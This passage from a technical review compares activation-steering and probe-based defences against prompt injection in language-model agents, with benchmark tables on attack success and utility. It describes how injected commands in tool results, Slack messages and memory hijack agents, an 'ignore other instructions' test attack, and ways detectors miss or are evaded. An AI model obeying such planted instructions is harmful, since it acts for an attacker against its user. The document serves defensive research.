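| DeBERTa filter | 0.034 | 47.2% | 17% |
| PIGuard | 0.011 | 58.2% | 11% |

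Most attacks that worked without the defensive prompts still worked with them. Spotlighting lowered the compromise rate only from 0.483 to 0.420, a difference that could be due to chance. Its benign utility is not meaningfully better than CounterSteer's, since a single task changes the score by almost two percentage points.

PIGuard and the DeBERTa filter stopped more attacks than CounterSteer, but they also deleted 56% and 61% of the harmless tool messages. An agent can do little for its user when most of its email is deleted. PromptGuard-2 deleted no harmless messages, but when it caught an attack, it removed the whole message. If it deletes Bob's email because of the planted command, the agent can no longer report that Bob wants to meet at ten. This is why the agent completed fewer tasks under attack with PromptGuard-2 than with no defence.

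The way Russinovich connected the filters contributes to this loss. He used AgentDojo's own method, which replaces the whole message. Removing only the suspicious sentences would probably have preserved more of the legitimate content. The comparison is fair to the filters as AgentDojo runs them, but it doesn't show how well they could perform at their best.

CounterSteer's advantage also depends on the model. On GLM-4.5-Air, PIGuard stopped every attack but lost 42% of benign utility, while CounterSteer had a compromise rate of 0.056 and lost none. On Llama-3.1-8B, PIGuard was the better choice, with a compromise rate of 0.006 at 92.3% benign utility, compared with CounterSteer's 0.050 at 100%. That model completes few tasks, so there are few successes for false alarms to prevent. On Qwen3-30B, CounterSteer's compromise rate of 0.072 was too close to the DeBERTa filter's 0.089 to tell which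 stopped attacks better, but the filter lost 45% of benign utility.

CounterSteer was the best defence in the table for a capable agent that faces many attacks, because it blocked most of them while the agent continued the user's work. PromptGuard-2 is a reasonable alternative if attacks are rare and every ordinary task matters. It let about twice as many attacks succeed but did not reduce performance on clean traffic.

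### Why the same defence has two scores

With CounterSteer, gpt-oss-20b has a compromise rate of 0.079 at 94.4% benign utility in the headline table and 0.091 at 90.6% in the comparison. Both results use the same model, direction and dose, but they come from separate runs. Runs differ even though the model always picks its most probable next token, because a tiny numerical difference can decide a near-tie between two tokens, and the agent may then take a different course. For the same reason, the undefended compromise rate of gpt-oss-20b varied from 0.432 to 0.489.

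Russinovich names one run per model as the official one instead of averaging the runs, and compares rival defences only with an undefended baseline from the same process. On gpt-oss-20b, the official run had a compromise rate of 0.079 (14 of 177 cases) and the other run had 0.091 (16 of 176). On Qwen3-30B, the official run had a rate of 0.072 (13 compromises) and a second run had 0.094 (17 compromises). The official run is the more favourable one on both models, so the headline figures are probably a little optimistic, but not by enough to change the ranking.

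### How much the evidence can bear

The random-direction control is less conclusive than the main results. On 141 cases with tools absent from the fitting data, attacks succeeded in 2.6% of cases with the fitted direction and in 19.1% with a matched random one. The exact test gave p = 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. This is the lowest value the test can give with seven random directions, because the fitted direction has a 1/8 chance of ranking first of the eight by luck. Reaching 0.05 would require at least 19 random directions.

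Testing more random directions would be worthwhile because their effects vary so much. On the data used for fitting, attack success under random directions of the same size ranged from 0 to 47.7%. Since some random edits stopped every attack, part of CounterSteer's protection may come from disturbing the retrieved text rather than from the particular direction. The two-way test is better evidence that the direction matters, but it is incomplete on Gemma-4-31B, the model with the lowest compromise rate under the defence.

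Another concern is that Russinovich chose among many configurations. On gpt-oss-20b, he tried at least 16 directions, 16 doses and 20 combinations or variants. To guard against lucky choices, he evaluated each final configuration only once on held-out parts of his own test sets. This precaution was useful because a rival configuration that had halved attack success on one development set, from 12.6% to 6.3%, did worse on the held-out data, with 16.7% against 4.2%. AgentDojo has no such held-out part, and Russinovich also compared configurations on it during development. The direction came from other data, but he may have favoured configurations that happened to do well on AgentDojo.

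He also implemented two of the rival methods himself. CachePrune had no public code, so he wrote his own version and first tried it in a setting close to the original paper's, where it cut attack success from 51% to 1%. That makes a serious error in his version unlikely, but CachePrune's developers might have tuned it better for gpt-oss-20b. Language-model agents wrote and ran much of the experimental code and drafted the text under his direction, while other agents tried to refute the results. He has released the code, the fitted directions and the individual model outputs so others can check the work.

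The closest independent study concerns a related attack that puts malicious text in a tool's description instead of its result. CounterSteer doesn't edit tool descriptions. *Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents* (2026) tested fixed steering vectors on one model, Qwen3-8B, and found that they could substantially change its resistance to the attack. Vectors computed as a difference in means often worked by making the attack less salient, not just by increasing refusals. The result supports fixed-vector steering in general but doesn't test CounterSteer's own figures. Yu and colleagues advise validating any such defence separately for each model, token position and attack channel, and CounterSteer's uneven results on GLM-4.5-Air and Llama-3.1-8B support that advice.

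## Can the edit be made to depend on the input?

CounterSteer applies the same editing rule to Bob's planted command and the two harmless emails beside it, so the agent completes slightly fewer ordinary tasks. An edit that acted only on suspicious text would avoid most of that loss. Some designs switch the edit on only when a test of the activations suggests an attack. Others use an edit that shrinks to almost nothing on benign text.

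A gate, which applies the edit only to some inputs, interferes less with the agent's ordinary work than applying the edit everywhere. But many of the probes used as gates react to a message's formatting or to how far the agent has got in its task. In the few direct comparisons on injections, no input-dependent method has clearly beaten a well-chosen fixed edit.

### A condition vector and a threshold

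*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAST, a method that uses two vectors. A behaviour vector pushes the model toward refusal, and a condition vector c determines whether CAST adds it. At a chosen layer, CAST computes the cosine similarity between a prompt's activation h and the projection of h onto c. If the similarity crosses a threshold, CAST adds the behaviour vector from then on.

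Suppose c = (1, 0, 0) and the threshold is 0.5. An activation of (3, 4, 0) has the projection (3, 0, 0) and a similarity of 3/5 = 0.6, so the gate opens. An activation of (1, 7, 0) has a similarity of 0.14, so the model runs unchanged.

A search over the training prompts sets the layer, the threshold, and whether the gate opens above or below that threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the search gave layer 7 and a gate that opens when the similarity is below 0.048. With a condition vector built from 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, the model refused 83.3% of harmful requests, up from 19.3%, but only 2.4% of harmless ones, up from 1.0%. Without the gate, the refusal vector made models refuse both kinds of request.

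A gate against prompt injection, however, has to detect that a command came from an untrusted source, or that the model is about to follow such a command. Harmfulness is the wrong condition because injected instructions are often harmless in themselves, as Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARGUS*. Forwarding an inbox, for example, is an ordinary request when the user makes it.

### An edit that vanishes on benign text

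Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, dispensed with the threshold. Their edit is a matrix Δ multiplied by the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh.

One method fits a matrix Δ so that, for an activation h, Δh is close to zero on benign prompts and close to a refusal vector r on malicious ones. It first finds the directions in which benign activations have almost no component (the null space) and discards the rest of h. It then uses regression to map what remains of the malicious activations onto r.

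For example, suppose benign activations vary only in their first two entries, so the null space is the third entry. Projecting a malicious prompt's activation of (2, 1, 3) onto the null space leaves (0, 0, 3), which the regression maps to r. A benign prompt at (2, 1, 0) has nothing left after the projection and gets no edit. A prompt at (2, 1, 0.3) gets a tenth of r, so the edit's strength varies smoothly with the input. Real benign activations have some component in every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the directions with the smallest components as the null space. The edit on benign text is therefore small but not exactly zero.

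AlphaSteer was tested on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters against seven kinds of jailbreak, which are attacks where the user tries to get the model to ignore its safety training. It raised the average share of attacks blocked from 21–48% to 92–98%, while the average score on four tests of usefulness changed by less than two points. Adding the refusal vector for every prompt blocked at least 99% of attacks but cut the usefulness score from 64–78 to 2–29.

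In the same tests, CAST scored zero on two sets of maths problems with every model. Sheng and colleagues say that its gate misclassified maths problems as malicious prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because on Llama-3.1-8B their own refusal vector left 37% and 65% of the answers correct even when they added it to every prompt. The vector in their version of CAST, or the strength at which they applied it, may also have lowered the scores.

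Later results for AlphaSteer are less favourable. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested it on Llama-3.1-8B against an attack that supplies the opening words of the model's reply, and the attack's success rate rose from 64.5% to 75%. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports a better trade-off on three models with a simpler design that multiplies the edit by a single number computed for each token. In Russinovich's pilot test against injections, AlphaSteer did worse than a fixed vector.

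The null space also protects text only if it resembles the benign sample. An unusual but harmless tool result could get a large edit, and an injection whose activations resemble those of ordinary text would get almost none.

### Capping a projection

Activation capping leaves a token alone while its projection stays within a normal range. Anthropic's *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses it to keep a model close to its usual assistant persona. With a lower limit τ, the rule is

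h′ = h + max(0, τ − h · d) d.

If τ = 1, a token with a projection of 0.2 moves up to 1, and a token at 1.7 does not change. Yu and colleagues' excess subtraction with λ = 1 is the same rule with an upper limit instead of a lower one.

A persona is the character a model adopts in its replies, whereas a role is the source assigned to a piece of text in the input. Keeping an agent's persona steady may not stop an injection, because the agent could forward the inbox to Bob while remaining a polite and helpful assistant. The same operator could, however, cap a role or behavioural direction.

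### A probe that triggers a line of reasoning

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect whether an agent's latest tool result contained an injection. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 across eight models on attacks, system prompts and workspaces absent from training. The models often obeyed the injections anyway. The researchers examined 634 Qwen3-8B turns in which the probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of them, the model recognised the risk in its reasoning but took no defensive action, as Gupta and Tembey (2026) note in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* In another 31%, the reasoning never mentioned the risk.

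Their defence, AGRI, uses the signal to try to change the agent's behaviour without editing its activations. Before each of the agent's turns, the probe reads the activation at the point where the reply will begin. If the score exceeds 0.5, AGRI starts the model's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injected instructions, and it does the same for the next three turns.

Dong and colleagues tested AGRI on the eight AgentDojo settings where attacks succeeded most often and compared it with a version that adds the passage at every turn. Utility in the table is the share of clean tasks completed.

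| Model | Attack success: undefended | Every turn | Gated | Utility: undefended | Every turn | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 54.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 50.7% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 82.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 89.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 66.8% |
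| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% |

The gate recovered much of the lost utility on five models and barely reduced security. But on the two largest models, a safety reminder after every tool result worked about as well without a probe. It cut attack success to 0.1% on Qwen3.5-27B and to zero on Gemma-4-31B, at similar utility. AGRI's advantage was greatest on Qwen3-8B, where 18.2% of attacks still succeeded with the reminder.

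*Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents*, which studied malicious tool descriptions on Qwen3-8B, compared fixed vectors, vectors that depend on the input, and vectors built with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features. Its difference-in-means vectors often made the attack less salient to the model, whereas AGRI makes the model think about the attack. An agent steered this way may be safer but less likely to warn its user that someone tried to hijack it.

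### Detection followed by correction

ICON, another 2026 defence, also starts with a probe. When the probe detects an injection, ICON corrects the model's attention so that the model relies less on the injected text and can continue with the user's task.

ARGUS deals with instructions hidden in images, video and audio, such as a line of text pasted beside a photograph. Lu and colleagues fitted probes to distinguish a model following the injected instruction from one following the user. The probes were almost perfectly accurate at most layers of Qwen2-VL-7B, which handles images and video, and of Kimi-Audio-7B. This accuracy means little by itself, because the researchers appended either the answer to the user's instruction or the answer to the attacker's, then read the activation at the last token. The probes could have been detecting which answer was appended rather than which instruction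 the model was following.

Steering gives better evidence. Steering the models along the probe's direction between layers 8 and 18 made them follow the attacker's instruction more often, and steering them the opposite way made them follow the user's more often. But steering just strongly enough to stop every attack also left the models less accurate on the user's question than they were without an attack. Lu and colleagues attribute part of this loss to the direction itself, which may overlap with one that impairs the model's work.

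After fitting one probe, ARGUS fitted another at right angles to it. In every medium at least two such probes exceeded 95% accuracy, so ARGUS could search the space they span for a direction that separates the two behaviours without harming utility. It runs a detector first, steers only if the detector finds an injection, computes the steering strength separately for each token, and then checks the output to see whether the defence worked.

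Lu and colleagues report almost complete protection with little loss of utility. Every test case used the same attack, an order to ignore other instructions and print a random string. Only the string and the text containing the attack varied. The training attacks were different, so the result shows some generalisation, but printing a string is much simpler than making a sequence of tool calls.

### Editing the cache without a gate

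For each request, CachePrune and V-Steer estimate how much the stored keys or values of the retrieved text contribute to the model's response, a calculation called attribution. They use the result to choose the edit, without checking whether an attack is present. CachePrune removes the parts of the cache that make the model treat data as an instruction.

V-Steer, which *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) introduces, edits only the values v in attention's weighted sum:

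output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

If Bob's command has an attention weight of 0.4 and V-Steer halves its value vector, the command's contribution falls from 0.4v to 0.2v, as if its attention weight had been halved. V-Steer needs only one edit during prefill, while changing the attention weights directly would require a new edit for each generated token. Changing the weights would also rule out the fast attention software that model servers use, because that software never stores the full table of weights.

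These methods avoid the all-or-nothing error of a gate, but unlike CounterSteer with its fixed direction, they need a separate attribution for every request.

### What a gate's probe may have learned

*Get my drift?* introduced TaskTracker, an early detector based on activations, in 2024. It records an activation before the model reads the external text and another afterwards, then classifies the difference. The user's request would affect both activations, while Bob's email would affect only the second, so the subtraction removes much of the request's effect.

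Probes that read a single activation lack this safeguard. The usual evaluation compares moments when the agent has just read an injection with other moments from the same attacked runs. These two groups also differ in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained a classifier without using the model, on seven numbers such as the step count and the length of the latest tool result. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in familiar applications, close to the 0.97 to 1.00 of probes that read activations.

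They then tested probes on three kinds of harmless cases that matched the attacks. A clean twin of Bob's attack is the same mailbox at the same point in the task, without the planted command. A look-alike has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. The third kind contains an ordinary instruction to a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They also trained new probes with clean twins and look-alikes among the negative examples. The table gives the share of cases flagged, as a median across six models, in applications the probes had been trained on.

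| Case | Standard probe | Probe trained with matched negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Attack without its usual formatting | 98% | 96% |
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% |

The standard probes followed the recipe of Dong and colleagues and used AGRI's threshold of 0.5. They ranked attacks above their clean counterparts with a median AUROC of 0.87, so they had learned something about the injection. But if they were used to gate the edit at that threshold, it would be applied to most of the harmless cases in the table.

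Dong and colleagues considered the problem of shortcuts. They found that more training data narrowed the gap between performance on the training set and on unfamiliar settings, and they took this as a sign that the probe relied less on peculiarities of the training data. But a narrow gap doesn't rule out a shortcut, because position in the conversation can separate the classes in both sets. Matched cases can detect such a shortcut, and they also show how to repair the probe, at least where the application is familiar.

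Even the repaired probe may not need the model's activations to separate these attacks. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on the words of the latest tool result, using the same matched data, and it distinguished AgentDojo's attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the probe did. It was less good at catching attacks without the usual formatting. Probes remain attractive because they reuse calculations the model already performs, and Anthropic already runs them on tool outputs in many of its products.

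### An attack that is present and an attack that works

Gupta and Tembey asked whether some internal signals respond to the presence of an injection and others to its success. They gave Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B 2,000 attacks each and 1,000 benign documents. Every input had a labelled task followed by labelled external content, so a detector couldn't tell attacks from benign documents by their position or headings. The underlying documents still differed, so the benign set was not the attack set with the injections removed.

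For each detector, they report two AUROCs, one for distinguishing successful attacks from the benign documents and one for distinguishing unsuccessful attacks from the same documents. Neither measures how well the detector distinguishes successful attacks from unsuccessful ones.

| Detector | Qwen: successful | Qwen: unsuccessful | Gemma: successful | Gemma: unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
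| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker measures how far attention shifts away from the user's instruction, and PIShield is a probe trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones. The exposure probe is the same kind AGRI uses. The role probe follows Ye and colleagues, but its score here is the probability of "system" rather than userness.

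On Qwen, a randomly chosen successful attack therefore had a higher system score than a randomly chosen benign document 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a failed attack. Weighting these figures by the 800 successful and 1,200 failed attacks gives the role probe's overall AUROC:

0.4 × 0.822 + 0.6 × 0.631 = 0.707.

The gap between 0.822 and 0.631 suggests that successful attacks look more like system text than failed ones do. The 0.822 figure doesn't mean that success can be predicted with 82% accuracy. The result is also consistent with Russinovich's finding that injections didn't read as system text on gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-30B, since an attack can score higher than a benign document even when both scores are low.

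The wording of the attacks could explain part of the gap. To get more successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed ones with versions that told the model to treat the embedded instruction as "the controlling request", and kept only the versions that worked. These make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma and 53 of the 800 on Qwen. This wording might raise the system score whether or not the score affects the model's behavior. The gap is smaller on Gemma, which has more of these attacks, so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

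A gate's errors depend on which signal it uses. PIShield was best at detecting attacks that the model would have resisted anyway, perhaps because a blatant injection is easy both to notice and to reject. The exposure probe ranked successful attacks higher. Kale and Vishwanath found something similar in unfamiliar applications. On four of six models, the agent obeyed far fewer of the attacks that their probe missed than of those it caught. A probe of AGRI's type may therefore flag too much harmless text but still catch most of the attacks that the agent would obey.

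### Rare attacks and the cost of a false alarm

Even an accurate gate opens mostly on harmless text if attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 inputs, of which 10 contain attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It produces

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms and 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false ones.

In the example, fewer than one alarm in ten is real, and actual detectors can do much worse. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared detectors on matched data from AgentDojo with the false-alarm rate set at 1%. The filter PIGuard caught only 2.1% of attacks, while two language models acting as judges caught 55 to 57%. At its ordinary threshold, PIGuard caught 73% of attacks but flagged 20% of benign inputs, which would mean about 2,000 false alarms in the example.

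The harm from those alarms depends on what the defence does next. If it deletes the message, the agent may be unable to do the user's task. If it applies a mild edit, the agent can usually still read the email and finish its work. CounterSteer's edit on gpt-oss-20b costs about 5.6% of ordinary tasks. Suppose that each input belongs to a separate task, that deletion always ruins the task, and that the edit ruins 5.6% of the tasks it touches. The losses over the 10,000 inputs would be:

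| Response | Tasks lost at 1% false alarms | Tasks lost at 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Delete flagged messages | 100 | 1,998 |
| Steer flagged messages | 6 | 112 |
| Steer every message | 559 | 559 |

A gate would therefore save hundreds of tasks even if it misfired often. It would be somewhat less secure than steering everything, because the attacks it misses get no edit. At gpt-oss-20b's compromise rates of 0.475 without steering and 0.079 with it, an average of 0.8 of the 10 attacks would succeed if everything were steered, and 1.0 would succeed with the gate that detects 95% of attacks. This assumes that the missed attacks are no more dangerous than the rest, which would be false if an attacker tried to evade the gate.

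False alarms can also cost money if each one sends the message to a slower second check. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that if 1% of tool results contain attacks, a standard probe at the 0.5 threshold would trigger about 315,000 checks per million results, compared with 74,000 for the probe trained on matched negatives. At one second per check, these would take about 88 hours and 21 hours, respectively.

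AGRI responds mildly when its probe flags text, which may be why it preserves utility even though probes of this kind flag so much harmless text. The loss of utility still varies by model. In Russinovich's own test setup, AGRI had a compromise rate of 0.062 and kept 78.0% of benign utility on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.100 and 100% on Qwen3-30B. On both models, its compromise rate is within a few cases out of 180 of CounterSteer's, too close to rank the two. On gpt-oss-20b, however, CounterSteer's ungated edit preserved more utility than AGRI's gated defence, by about nine of 55 tasks.

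## Does a direction fitted in one setting work in another?

A defender fits a direction on one collection of attacks and then relies on it against others. The agent will meet new attack wordings, read text from new tools and take on longer tasks, and its owner may replace the model. In the published tests, directions carried over fairly well to unfamiliar attacks from the same source but badly to other sources of text, even within one benchmark. A direction that carries over may still need a different steering strength or layer.

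### An average can hide opposite effects

Before asking whether steering vectors transfer, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, checked how reliably they work in the setting they came from. They built difference-in-means vectors from 40 sets of two-option questions, where one option showed a behaviour and the other didn't. The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. To measure a model's preference, they subtracted one logit from the other:

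m = logit(option showing the behaviour) − logit(other option).

Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. If the line rises from m = −1 to m = 2 over that range, the slope is 3/3 = 1. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it should strengthen.

The slope for each question varied widely in every set, and in several sets almost half the questions had a negative slope. A defence could have the same problem, lowering attack success on average while making some attacks more effective. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, CounterSteer enabled a couple of attacks while blocking many more.

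Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors moved the model more easily toward B than toward A, or toward "Yes" than toward "No", even though the researchers had balanced the letters and words when they built the vectors.

They then added instructions to the system text or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. A vector's steerability under the original prompts predicted its steerability under the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen. Steering had a smaller effect on average under the changed prompts, and for several behaviours the vector transferred poorly. Vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, but the link was weak. This is a drawback for a defender, who most needs the vector when a new kind of text makes the agent behave differently.

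Both models are old, and choosing between two letters is much simpler than carrying out a task with tools. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), by Joschka Braun, examines the activations behind each vector to find what causes the variation. One of its predictors of steerability is the cosine similarity between the individual activation differences and their average, which a defender can compute before steering the model. In the earlier arithmetic and weather example, the differences were (3, −1, 0) and (3, 1, 0) and their average was (3, 0, 0), so each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the average.

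Some directions transfer well. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) steers whether a model calls a tool. On five models, stronger steering raised the rate of tool calls from near zero to near one, and the models still mostly chose a suitable tool. When a direction was fitted on several tools and applied in reverse, it made calls much less likely for all six held-out tools. A defender should check that a direction that transfers widely isn't just suppressing tool calls, because an agent that stops calling tools also stops obeying injections.

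### The same vector at a different dose

Researchers often calibrate a steering vector on single questions in a chat and then use it in an agent. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) tested this practice on six open-weights models, steering them to refuse more or fewer requests. Each model received the same 200 requests in an ordinary chat and in an agent loop, where it could alternate between reasoning and calling dummy tools.

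The first version of the paper, from July 2026, compared the two settings with a ratio:

T = change in behaviour in the agent / change in behaviour in the chat.

At one dose per model, T ranged from 0.43 to 2.00, which suggested that some models amplify steering inside an agent and others weaken it. Pinto withdraws that interpretation in the current version of the paper. He tested a range of doses, and in all five cases he could score, T was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. When he steered Qwen2.5-7B toward refusal, for example, T ranged from 0.84 to 10.05.

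The ratio T can change this much when one response curve is shifted along the dose axis. If the agent needs less steering than the chat, a low dose changes the agent but barely changes the chat, so T is large. A high dose changes both almost completely, so T is close to 1. Pinto therefore fitted an S-shaped curve in each setting and compared the midpoints, the doses that produce half the effect.

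| Model and change | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Agent as share of chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusal | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| OLMo-2-7B, less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B, more refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% |

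The units differ between models, so only the last column can be compared across models. Pinto excluded two more cases that failed a validity check, one because the model's output had become incoherent.

The direction carried over from chat to agents. On three model families, the edit reached the final layer at 83 to 116% of its strength in chat, and the curves levelled off at nearly the same height in both settings. The effective dose changed, with most agents needing less steering than chat and Llama needing more. The evidence for Llama is thin, since its shift could be due to chance under a stricter rule about which doses to include.

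The length of the activation vectors doesn't explain the shifts in required dose. The vectors were 9 to 14% shorter in the agent, so a fixed edit changed their direction more, which should lower the required dose on every model. But Llama needed a higher dose, and the shift for Qwen2.5-7B was far larger than the difference in length would predict. Pinto also registered a prediction that Gemma would need a higher dose in the agent, but it needed a lower one. For now, the only way to find the right dose for the agent is to measure it in the agent.

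The tools may not account for the whole shift, because the system text in the chat encouraged the model to comply and the agent's did not. Pinto also studied refusal rather than injections. Errors of this size could still matter to a defence, since a dose set in chat would be about a sixth too low for Llama's agent, and Russinovich found that cutting CounterSteer's dose by a fifth could remove most of its protection against changed arguments.

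### Slack, email and memory

The tests by Yu and colleagues are more directly relevant to injections. On Qwen-2.5-7B, they compared directions fitted on text from artificial tool results, AgentDojo's Slack environment, and persistent memory (notes that an agent saves and rereads later).

Each direction reduced the success of attacks from the source it was fitted on. The tool-result direction cut the success rate of tool-result attacks from 85.2% to 15.4%, the Slack direction cut that of Slack attacks from 33.3% to 21.8%, and the memory direction cut that of memory attacks from 62.4% to 18.5%. Directions fitted on a different source did much less than the matching one. For example, the tool-result direction left the success rates of Slack and memory attacks close to their undefended levels.

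The three directions differ in kind as well as source. Yu and colleagues fitted the tool-result and memory directions on text with and without authority, whereas the Slack direction is behavioural. The tool-result direction could therefore have failed in Slack because it was the wrong kind of direction. In another test, they avoided this problem by swapping behavioural directions between Slack and AgentDojo's office suite.

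| Attacks in | No edit | Direction from the same environment | Direction from the other environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 34.6% | 21.8% | 32.2% |
| Office suite | 31.2% | 20.2% | 30.5% |

Almost all the protection disappeared, even though the model and the benchmark stayed the same. A direction fitted on hijackings through Slack messages evidently captures a lot that is specific to those hijackings.

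The memory result makes it more likely that the role direction failed in the earlier Slack test at least partly because it came from artificial prompts. The memory direction is also a role direction, since it separates trusted notes from untrusted ones, and it strongly reduced attacks on memory. Role directions can therefore control behaviour when they come from text similar to what the agent sees in use.

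A fitted direction lost less of its effect on new attacks from a familiar source. Yu and colleagues sorted the attacks into four families, fitted a behavioural direction on three and tested it on the fourth. Averaged over the four choices of held-out family, attack success in Slack fell from 34.6% to 24.6%. Fitting on all four families lowered it to 21.2%, so the directions fitted on three achieved 75% of that reduction. In the office suite, attack success fell from 31.2% to 22.5% with three families and to 18.8% with all four, so three achieved 70% of the reduction.

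In CounterSteer, a single direction per model protected agents in all four AgentDojo workspaces, which seems to contradict the poor transfer between environments. Its fitting data were more varied, and subtracting each task's average removed some of what is specific to one kind of text. It also edits whole tool results at three layers, while most of Yu and colleagues' edits change one token at one layer. Any of these differences could explain the better transfer, and varying them one at a time would show which matters.

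### Why a readable role doesn't guarantee a portable edit

Yu and colleagues tested whether the role signal is mixed up with the source of the text, as the poor transfer might suggest. Their 120 examples covered three sources and both roles. At layer 20, a probe distinguished the roles with an AUROC of 0.972. After they removed the part of the activations from which a linear probe could identify the source, the role AUROC fell only to 0.958.

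The role direction is almost perpendicular to the removed source information. The angle between them is 81.2 degrees, and cos²(81.2°) is about 0.023, so only 2.3% of the direction's squared length lay in the removed part. In a set of 96 attacked runs, removing the source information left 96% of the edit's protective effect, so the edit evidently doesn't work by hiding where the text came from.

An edit can still fail to transfer if each source uses a different part of the activation to represent role. In this invented example, the third entry identifies the source:

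| | Slack | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Command with authority | (1, 0, 5) | (0, 1, −5) |
| Same command as data | (−1, 0, 5) | (0, −1, −5) |

Deleting the third entry removes the average difference between the sources. A probe that adds the first two entries still separates the roles perfectly, giving 1 for both commands with authority and −1 for both data versions. But a direction fitted only on Slack is (1, 0, 0), and every memory token projects to zero on it. Excess subtraction with a benign mean of zero would leave those tokens unchanged. Constant subtraction would change their first entry, which is unrelated to authority in memory.

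This is one possible explanation, and Yu and colleagues' experiments neither confirm it nor rule it out. Their probes show that role becomes readable at different layers for tool results and memory. On prompts with an unfamiliar template, a probe for tool results on Qwen-2.5-7B was perfectly accurate by layer 4. The probe for memory was only 59% accurate at that layer and reached 95% at layer 24. A layer chosen for one source may therefore be a poor choice for the other.

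### A single-token edit in a longer task

The best layer to steer also depends on how long the agent has been working. Yu and colleagues found that steering Qwen-2.5-7B worked best at layer 24 on short artificial prompts. They then compared layer 24 with layer 20 by editing the pre-action token in 96 attacked AgentDojo runs. Without an edit, 84.4% of these runs succeeded.

| Runs and edit | Number of runs | Attack success, layer 20 | Attack success, layer 24 |
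|---|---|---|---|
| One step, pre-action token | 40 | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Two steps, pre-action token | 12 | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Three or more steps, pre-action token | 44 | 38.6% | 84.1% |
| All runs, pre-action token | 96 | 31.3% | 54.2% |
| All runs, whole tool result | 96 | 28.1% | 32.3% |

In one-step runs, the choice of layer hardly mattered. In runs of three or more steps, attacks still succeeded 84.1% of the time with the edit at layer 24, about the same as the undefended rate for the whole set. A defender who chose the layer by testing on short prompts would have picked layer 24, which gave almost no protection in long tasks.

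Editing every token of the tool result at layer 24 held attack success across all 96 runs to 32.3%. Editing at both layer 20 and layer 22 lowered it to 27.1%. These results fit the explanation that changing only the pre-action token leaves the injected command intact in the tokens of the tool result, where later processing can pick it up again through attention. Yu and colleagues found that attention to the markup around the tool result rose from 0.312 at layer 20 to 0.445 at layer 24, which is consistent with the model reading that text again. They have not identified which components cause the failure, and it isn't clear why it appears mainly in longer runs.

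On this evidence, CounterSteer's approach of editing all tool tokens at several layers is safer. But it may not be enough, since the edit protected GLM-4.5-Air poorly in multi-turn tasks with unfamiliar tools.

### Replacing the model

A direction is defined in one model's activation space. The same coordinates needn't mean the same thing in another model, and the vectors may have a different number of entries. Transfer can fail even between closely related models. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar compared instruction-tuned models with related models trained to reason at length, such as Llama-3.1-8B and a version distilled from DeepSeek's R1. A direction for cognitive biases that controlled the instruction-tuned model did not transfer cleanly to the reasoning model under the same procedure. They steered with a probe's direction,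 which may explain part of the failure.

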